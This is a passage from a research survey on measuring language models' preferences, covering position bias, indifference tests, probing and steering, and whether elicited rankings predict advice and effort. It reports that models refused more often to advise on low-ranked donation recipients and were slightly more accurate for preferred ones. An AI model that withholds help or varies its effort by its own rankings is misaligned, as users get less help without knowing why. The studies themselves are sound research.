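| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 4.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | over 10 | −0.7 |

In most of these models, the lean is much stronger when the portfolios are identical, which is evidence against a fixed bonus. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because in the last column a bonus for "A" on some pairs cancels a bonus for "B" on others, while the score counts both as bias.

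However, the lean doesn't seem to grow gradually as the options get closer. Buchanan and Foster sorted the pairs of different portfolios into three groups by how hard the choice should be, and the average bonus differed by less than 1 logit between groups in every model. Gemma 4's gap of more than 10 may therefore be a response to seeing the same portfolio twice, which would make it poor evidence about a choice between clearly different options, such as a car and $3,000.

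The lean also depends on the prompt's layout and wording. Ministral's score rose from 0.088 to 0.725 when the original prompt was replaced with a compact, table-like one, and Gemma 2's fell from 0.797 to 0.173 when some of the words changed. If picking one label is a convention for indifference, these two models' choices fit it with some prompts and split more evenly with others.

Position bias also affected choices between portfolios that differed, according to results in Buchanan and Foster's appendix. The seven open-weight models picked the same label in both orders in 0 percent of comparisons when one portfolio dominated the other, 14 percent when the riskier portfolio had the higher return, and 42 percent when the fitted formula gave two different portfolios equal utility. There were 1,260 comparisons of each kind. These results contradict what Buchanan and Foster state in their main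 text, that models show this bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same and that it therefore has no economic consequence.

Reasoning before answering doesn't remove the bias. The average bonus grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, and for Qwen 3 8B it switched from "A" to "B". Reasoning also makes the models respond more strongly to the portfolios, so the bonus should be compared with the effect of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed as "A" had the same effect as about 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning and 14 with it. The equivalent figure roughly tripled for Gemma 2 and nearly doubled for Qwen 3 8B.

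### Choosing by position

An indifferent model and a model that ignores the options can give the same answers to a single pair. Testing them on many pairs whose options differ greatly can distinguish them. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, asked 28 models to book hotel rooms in New York, at prices from $45 to $1,650 a night, and showed the options in both orders. At temperature 0, five small models took the first-listed room between 88 and 100 percent of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B did so in every case.

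Llama 3.2 1B always picks the same label, whatever the rooms' price, star rating or reviews. Kireyev treats this as a failure that makes preferences impossible to estimate. One could define indifference so that the model counts as indifferent between all these rooms, but the definition would apply equally to a program that always prints "A".

Sampling could reveal a preference that a large bonus for the first position hides under greedy decoding, so Kireyev repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7. Four of the five models still took the first room 89 to 99 percent of the time. The decoder kept only the top 95 percent of the probability, so it dropped any second option with a share below 5 percent, which made weak preferences hard to see. The fifth model, Qwen3 0.6B, took the first room 98.5 percent of the time under greedy decoding and 52.2 percent under sampling. The attributes of the rooms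 explained almost none of its choices under sampling. Neither the order-dependent split nor the even one, which looks like indifference, is much evidence of the model's preferences about hotels.

Llama 3.1 8B is a less clear case. At a temperature of 0.7, it took the first room 89.2 percent of the time, but a higher price still made it less likely to choose a room. By a rough calculation from Kireyev's estimates, the second room would have to be about 18 times cheaper to make up for its position. In lists of five hotels, the model took the first one only 61 percent of the time, and it was as sensitive to price as Mistral-Nemo 12B, which Kireyev counts as engaging with the options. So Llama 3.1 8B seems to prefer cheaper rooms, but its position bias nearly always overrides that preference when there are only two.

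### Allowing a neutral answer

A simpler way to test whether a model is indifferent is to offer indifference as an answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings don't replicate when the model can choose indifference. They conclude that a small change in method can change what an evaluation seems to show about a model's values.

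A model that says it has no preference may still lean toward one option in a forced choice. Suppose a model gives x a probability of 0.10, y a probability of 0.04 and "no preference" 0.86. If the odds between x and y stayed the same in a forced choice, it would pick x 71 percent of the time. For a question such as whose life to save, training may also have taught the model that the neutral answer is the proper one. In that case, neither answer is obviously the better guide to what the model prefers, because the neutral answer may only repeat a norm and the forced choice measures a leaning that the model wouldn't endorse.

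A single neutral answer such as "No preference" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the options are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that the model is declining to answer. *Mind the Gap* reduces this ambiguity by using "Equal" and "Depends" as separate answers.

Adding answer options doesn't remove order effects either. Khan and colleagues gave five large models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. They reversed the scale or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human answers.

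### The small-improvement test

Philosophers who write about incomparable options, notably Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, discuss a way to tell indifference from a gap in preferences without asking the person to report either. If the person in the earlier example, who can't decide between a week in Lisbon and a week in Oslo, holds them equally good, then she should prefer Oslo plus one pound to Lisbon, because it is better than Oslo alone. If she prefers Oslo plus one pound to Oslo alone but is still torn between it and Lisbon, she can't have held the two cities equally good.

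Philosophers disagree about what she has instead of indifference. The cities may be incomparable. Chang argues that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A more modest explanation is that one city is better by her own standards and she just doesn't know which.

For a model, we can state the test in log-odds, after correcting for position. Suppose x and y have a log-odds gap of 0, and the model prefers a slightly improved x to the original with 73 percent probability, a gap of 1. If each option has one fixed utility with the same independent Gumbel noise, the improved x should also beat y by 1. If there is a preferential gap between x and y, the odds between the improved x and y should hardly change. The table extends this test to all four explanations.

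| Explanation | Improved x against x | Improved x against y |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Improved x ahead | Moves towards improved x |
| Preferential gap | Improved x ahead | Hardly moves until the improvement is large |
| Conflicting rankings | Improved x ahead | Hardly moves, because most rankings strongly favour one side |
| No engagement | No lead | Doesn't move |

Comparing the improved x with the original is an essential control, because without it a model that ignores the options would appear to have gaps everywhere.

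Conflicting rankings are harder to rule out. Suppose a model reasons before answering, and half its chains of thought favour x with a probability of 0.99 while the other half favour y equally strongly, so its overall split is 50/50. Improving x enough to add 1 to its log-odds after every chain raises the choice rate for x only from 50 to 51.2 percent. If the model had been evenly split after each chain, the rate would have risen to 73 percent. A researcher would have to look at the label probabilities after individual chains to distinguish conflicting rankings from a gap.

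### What graded probabilities make difficult

In the philosophers' version, any improvement, however small, should settle the choice between two equally good options. With probabilities, a small improvement may have only a small effect, so the researcher has to know how large a shift indifference predicts. The strength of the preference for the improved option over the original is not a reliable guide to that shift, because near-copies are easy to compare. Our traveller reliably takes the extra pound, however little it matters to her. If adding the pound barely changes her odds of choosing that trip over Lisbon, she may have a preferential gap, or she may be indifferent and value the pound very little.

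A series of improvements would be more informative than a single one. An experimenter could raise the money offered against the car from $2,000 to $5,000 in steps of $100 and read the logits at each step. The log-odds of choosing the money should rise steadily through zero if there is indifference at a single point, whereas a gap should keep them flat near zero for a stretch before they rise. A truly flat stretch would also rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit. If $3,000 and $4,000 both tie exactly with the car, that model gives them the same average utility and so predicts that they tie with each other, but any sensible language model would put more probability on $4,000. The researcher would have to allow for rounding, since low-precision logits can stay level over several small steps.

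Mazeika and colleagues' use of three sums of money resembles this test, but their steps are much too large, with each sum roughly three times the last. Ajayi and colleagues' series of gradually improved options are closer. If a model's curve stays near one half for several steps, even though the model ranks those steps correctly against each other, that could be a sign of a gap.

For most of their models, though, each point on the curve is a count of answers at temperature 0. Suppose "A" has a bonus of 2 logits, and successive steps change the preference for the ladder's option from −1 to 0 to 1. The model picks "A" in both orders at all three steps, so it chooses the ladder's option in one of the two orders each time, a rate of one half. The curve appears to show a gap even though the underlying log-odds have moved by 2.

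## Do elicited preferences predict what models do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions where nothing depends on the model's answer. People's answers to such questions often fail to predict how they act, which is why economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. A language model's closest thing to action is what it writes when nobody has asked what it prefers, such as advice, a refusal or an essay. Elicited rankings predict a model's advice very well and its refusals moderately well, but hardly predict the quality of its work.

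### From general principles to particular cases

The mildest test compares a model's answers to general questions with its choices in specific cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and several concrete cases for each. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people. For each question, they compared how often a model endorsed a principle across ten paraphrases with how often it followed that principle in the cases. The two rates differed on average by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually gave neutral answers to the general questions.

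Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, so by this measure the stated principles predicted almost nothing. But the researchers designed the cases to find out what makes a model change its answer, so large differences aren't surprising. Some of the general questions weren't about the model's preferences. One asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching cases told the model to choose a partner as if it were Peter or Kate. The "revealed" preferences were also forced choices, so the study compares two sets of questionnaire answers.

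Mazeika and colleagues had models answer questions in their own words. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed half the time with two possible answers and a fifth of the time with five, so how impressive this result is depends on how many answers were possible. The models were also still answering questions about which outcome they favour.

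### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible donation recipients. They ranked the recipients by each model's pairwise choices and also asked the model to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The ranking implied by the model's advice correlated with its preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

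The pairwise advice therefore matched the pairwise preferences at least as closely as the two measures of preference matched each other. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" may be almost the same question for a model, especially when both offer the same pairs. The user's prompt also called the decision subjective, which Slama and colleagues acknowledge may have implicitly permitted the models to use their own preferences.

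Refusals are further from the original question. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer to each donation question. All five models refused more often when the recipients ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user asking about a low-ranked organisation may therefore get less help without knowing why. But the ranking may not cause the refusals, since training could teach a model both to rank a controversial organisation low and to avoid advising people about it.

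### Accuracy and effort

The same researchers tested whether models perform better when the task benefits recipients they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the model that it was helping a user in a competition where correct answers would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when the recipient ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Two others showed no clear relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate when the recipient ranked higher, but this was statistically significant on only one of the two sets of questions.

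Even the clearest effect was tiny. In the model with the correlation of 0.64, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. Such a small difference can produce a high correlation because averaging each recipient's accuracy over 9,427 questions removes most of the noise. Slama and colleagues found no effect on two sets of longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

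*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses tasks with more room for improvement. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and stated what the sponsor would fund if the model's entry won, such as saving a number of people of a given nationality or animals of a given species. The researchers had already fitted each model's utilities for these outcomes. They compared pairs of texts whose prompts differed only in whether the prize came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three language models, which couldn't see the prizes, picked the better text in each pair.

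The table shows the results of this comparison and three others that the researchers used as checks. The win rates exclude ties. The last column shows in how many of the 28 combinations of model and task the first version was clearly better.

| First version against second | Win rate of the first | 95% interval | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize against low-utility prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 |
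| Told to make a great effort against not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | – |

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because each combination had 300 pairs and, after correcting for 28 tests, a model had to win about 59 percent of its pairs to count. The pooled result is more informative. Even at the top of its interval, 53.6 percent, the effect of the prize in log-odds would be only about an eighth of the effect of telling the model to try hard. That instruction also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred prize added fewer than two words.

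### Should preferences show up as effort?

One objection is that the experiment compared good prizes with other good prizes. An agent deciding how much effort $e$ to make would maximise

$$p(e)\,\Delta u-c(e)$$

where $p(e)$ is its chance of winning, $\Delta u$ is how much better the prize is than no prize, and $c(e)$ is the cost of effort. If effort costs nothing, the agent should do its best for any prize with a positive $\Delta u$. In three of the four kinds of prize, every outcome was a number of lives saved. A model that cared about all of them might therefore write equally well for its favourite and its least favourite.

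But in that case, any good prize should produce better writing than no prize. The researchers found that even a promise to save 1,000 human lives made no difference. The models could have written better, because they did when told to try harder.

The models might also have recognised that the competition was fictional. The researchers reply that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion, and that harmful prizes, such as funding for bioweapons, lowered quality in the same kind of prompt. That drop in quality shows that the models took the prizes into account. But developers deliberately train models to react to harmful causes, and a model could have learned to do so without treating ordinary outcomes as reasons to work harder.

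A more serious objection is that effort may be the wrong measure for an assistant. A conscientious translator works just as carefully for a client whose cause she dislikes, so equal effort doesn't show that she has no preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may similarly create strong pressure to perform well whoever benefits. If so, preferences could still affect behaviour when the task is ambiguous or the training is weaker. Their other explanation is that the rankings reflect associations learned from text rather than goals.

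Both explanations fit the results. Donation advice leaves the decision to the model, so preferences should appear there if helpfulness suppresses them elsewhere. It also resembles the question that produced the rankings, so the rankings should appear there even if they are only associations. A better test would give a model discretion without asking anything like the original question. For example, an agent could have to buy supplies from one of several equally good firms that each support a different cause.

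### A direction that changes choices

Evidence from inside a network more strongly supports the claim that preferences guide behaviour. The probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* predicts the utility of a task, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, from the model's activations on a prompt that contains only that task. The probe therefore can't simply be detecting which option the model is about to name.

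On new tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on another network's representation of the same texts did worse, so the subject of a task doesn't fully explain these correlations.

The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character and compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses to similar requests. Harmless responses had scored 4.5 points higher when Gemma played the usual assistant, but harmful ones scored 1.2 points higher when it played the evil character. The evil prompt also narrowed the gap on the comparison probe, but harmful responses never scored higher there. Gemma's activations along this direction therefore seem to depend on what the character favours, not just on what the text is about.

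They also changed the activations directly while Gemma read a pair of tasks, adding the direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. When the change was 6 percent of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the change reduced this to about 1 percent, and a random direction of the same size had no effect.

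Changing these activations is enough to change a choice, but this doesn't show that Gemma's ordinary choices depend on the same direction. The direction also separates true statements from false ones and can override the model's refusals of harmful requests, so it may represent something broader than a ranking of tasks, such as approval. The methods the researchers tried on Qwen didn't produce a comparable effect.

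These findings are compatible with the failure of the incentives because the two studies measured preferences about different things. In one, the model chose which task to do next, and post-training teaches models to take on some tasks and refuse others. In the other, the model compared events in the world that it was supposed to bring about by writing well. A model could have strong dispositions about what to write without having any about events such as which animals survive.

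### The model or the character?

If playing an evil character reverses a model's preferences, it's unclear whether those preferences were ever the model's own. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model is better understood as a simulator that can produce many characters. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing roles. On these views, the preferences belong to the characters, and the helpful assistant is just the one that post-training has made the default.

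The opposing view is that a single agent plays all the characters. If that agent had its own preferences, probes trained on several characters might show a shared bias towards those preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports no clear sign of such a bias.

However, the characters don't seem to have completely separate mechanisms either. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. That prediction has the right sign but explains only about 6 percent of the variation. Steering worked much better. Across six characters, adding or subtracting the assistant's direction moved the rate at which Gemma chose a task between about 5 and 95 percent.

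The ICML 2026 abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", while the full paper says only that some preference information transfers. The weaker claim is safer, because a probe trained on Qwen's usual assistant was almost useless for a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, and vice versa. Personas created by a prompt may share more of the representation than personas created by fine-tuning.

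Whether preferences belong to the model or the character also affects what counts as incoherence. Suppose a model prefers poems to tax forms as the assistant, but tax forms to poems when a prompt tells it to be an accountant. These preferences conflict if they belong to the model, but not if they belong to two separate characters. Like Broome's remedy of including the context in the option, this defence needs a limit, or it could be used to explain away any inconsistency. Researchers would therefore have to identify characters by something other than the choices in question, such as an explicit persona prompt.

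### When does a model really want something?

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when attributing them explains its behaviour well. The view doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the system, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. David Chalmers, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), notes that if interpretationism is right, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires.

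The hard part is deciding which desires explain a model's behaviour. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists and many dispositionalists (who define desires by what an agent is disposed to do) agree that what counts is how the agent acts. On either view, a model's ranking of answers to a questionnaire is only a small part of the evidence about its desires. If a model wanted to save as many pandas as possible, we would expect it to write a better essay when pandas' survival depended on the essay.

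An interpretationist could instead say that the model wants to do what the user asks and to avoid serious harm. This explains all four rows of the table, including why the model tries harder when told to but not when offered a prize it prefers. On this view, the failed incentives are evidence against one set of desires, but not against desires in general. A critic could reply that "it follows its training" predicts the same behaviour without mentioning desires. Interpretationists would then have to show that attributing desires to the model also predicts its behaviour in situations unlike those used in training.

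Others require the right kind of internal state as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but they remain tentative about beliefs and desires. The preference direction in Gemma is relevant because it tracks the model's evaluations and can change its choices. But *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether tools for studying a network's internals can identify a desire on their own. For example, the direction also affects truth judgements and refusals, so someone who started with true and false statements might call it a belief, even though someone who looked only at choices between tasks would call it a preference.

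### Do models have to be coherent?

We can criticise a person with cyclic preferences as irrational, but it is less clear that this criticism applies to a language model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out two difficulties for applying such standards to models' beliefs. First, models learn from incoherent text, so it is unclear why they should be coherent. Second, token probabilities are probabilities of words, not degrees of belief in what a sentence says.

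The first difficulty is even clearer for preferences. Suppose a third of writers rank three options x > y > z, a third rank them y > z > x, and a third rank them z > x > y. Two thirds of writers then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. A pretrained model that reproduced these shares would have cyclic preferences by the usual tests. Coherence would be the wrong standard for this model, because any change that removed the cycle would make its forecasts worse.

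But an assistant that gives cyclic advice in its own voice could lead a user through a money pump, and she would lose money whether or not the model has desires. This is a practical worry because, in the donation results, models' rankings did affect the advice they gave. A cycle in a ranking does no harm, however, if the ranking never affects advice or action, as seems largely true of the prizes in the writing competition.

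A high probability for an option's label doesn't by itself show that the model strongly prefers the option. Even if a model passes every coherence test, we need a separate argument that it ought to pass them.

### Transition probabilities instead of utilities

The blog post *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* goes further and proposes replacing utility functions with a description of a model's possible states and the probabilities of moving from one to another. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the next-token probabilities are the transition probabilities. The post's two main reasons are that models' choices depend heavily on the prompt and that the same input can give different outputs.

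The second reason isn't good, because random utility models already allow an agent with fixed utilities to choose differently on different occasions. The first reason is stronger. The post uses Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes in context and wording, and weak ones, which appear only as averages over many trials. The donation rankings are fairly strong by this standard, since they held when the task changed from choosing a favourite to advising a user. Many exchange rates between lives look weak, because they shrank when the prompt made the trade-off explicit.

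But a utility function is a hypothesis about a pattern in the transition probabilities, so the two aren't rival explanations. Every model that generates text one token at a time has transition probabilities, whether or not its choices are coherent, so the hypothesis can be wrong. It can also save a great deal of work, because fitted utilities predict most choices on pairs left out of the fit. A table of transition probabilities would cover those pairs only after someone ran the model on them.

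The proposal makes more sense as safety advice. The post argues that we need near-guarantees about how a model will respond to the inputs it will actually receive, and suggests starting with a narrow range of inputs and widening it gradually. A utility function fitted to pairs of prizes would have been a poor basis for such a guarantee, because it didn't predict how well the same models wrote when those prizes were at stake.
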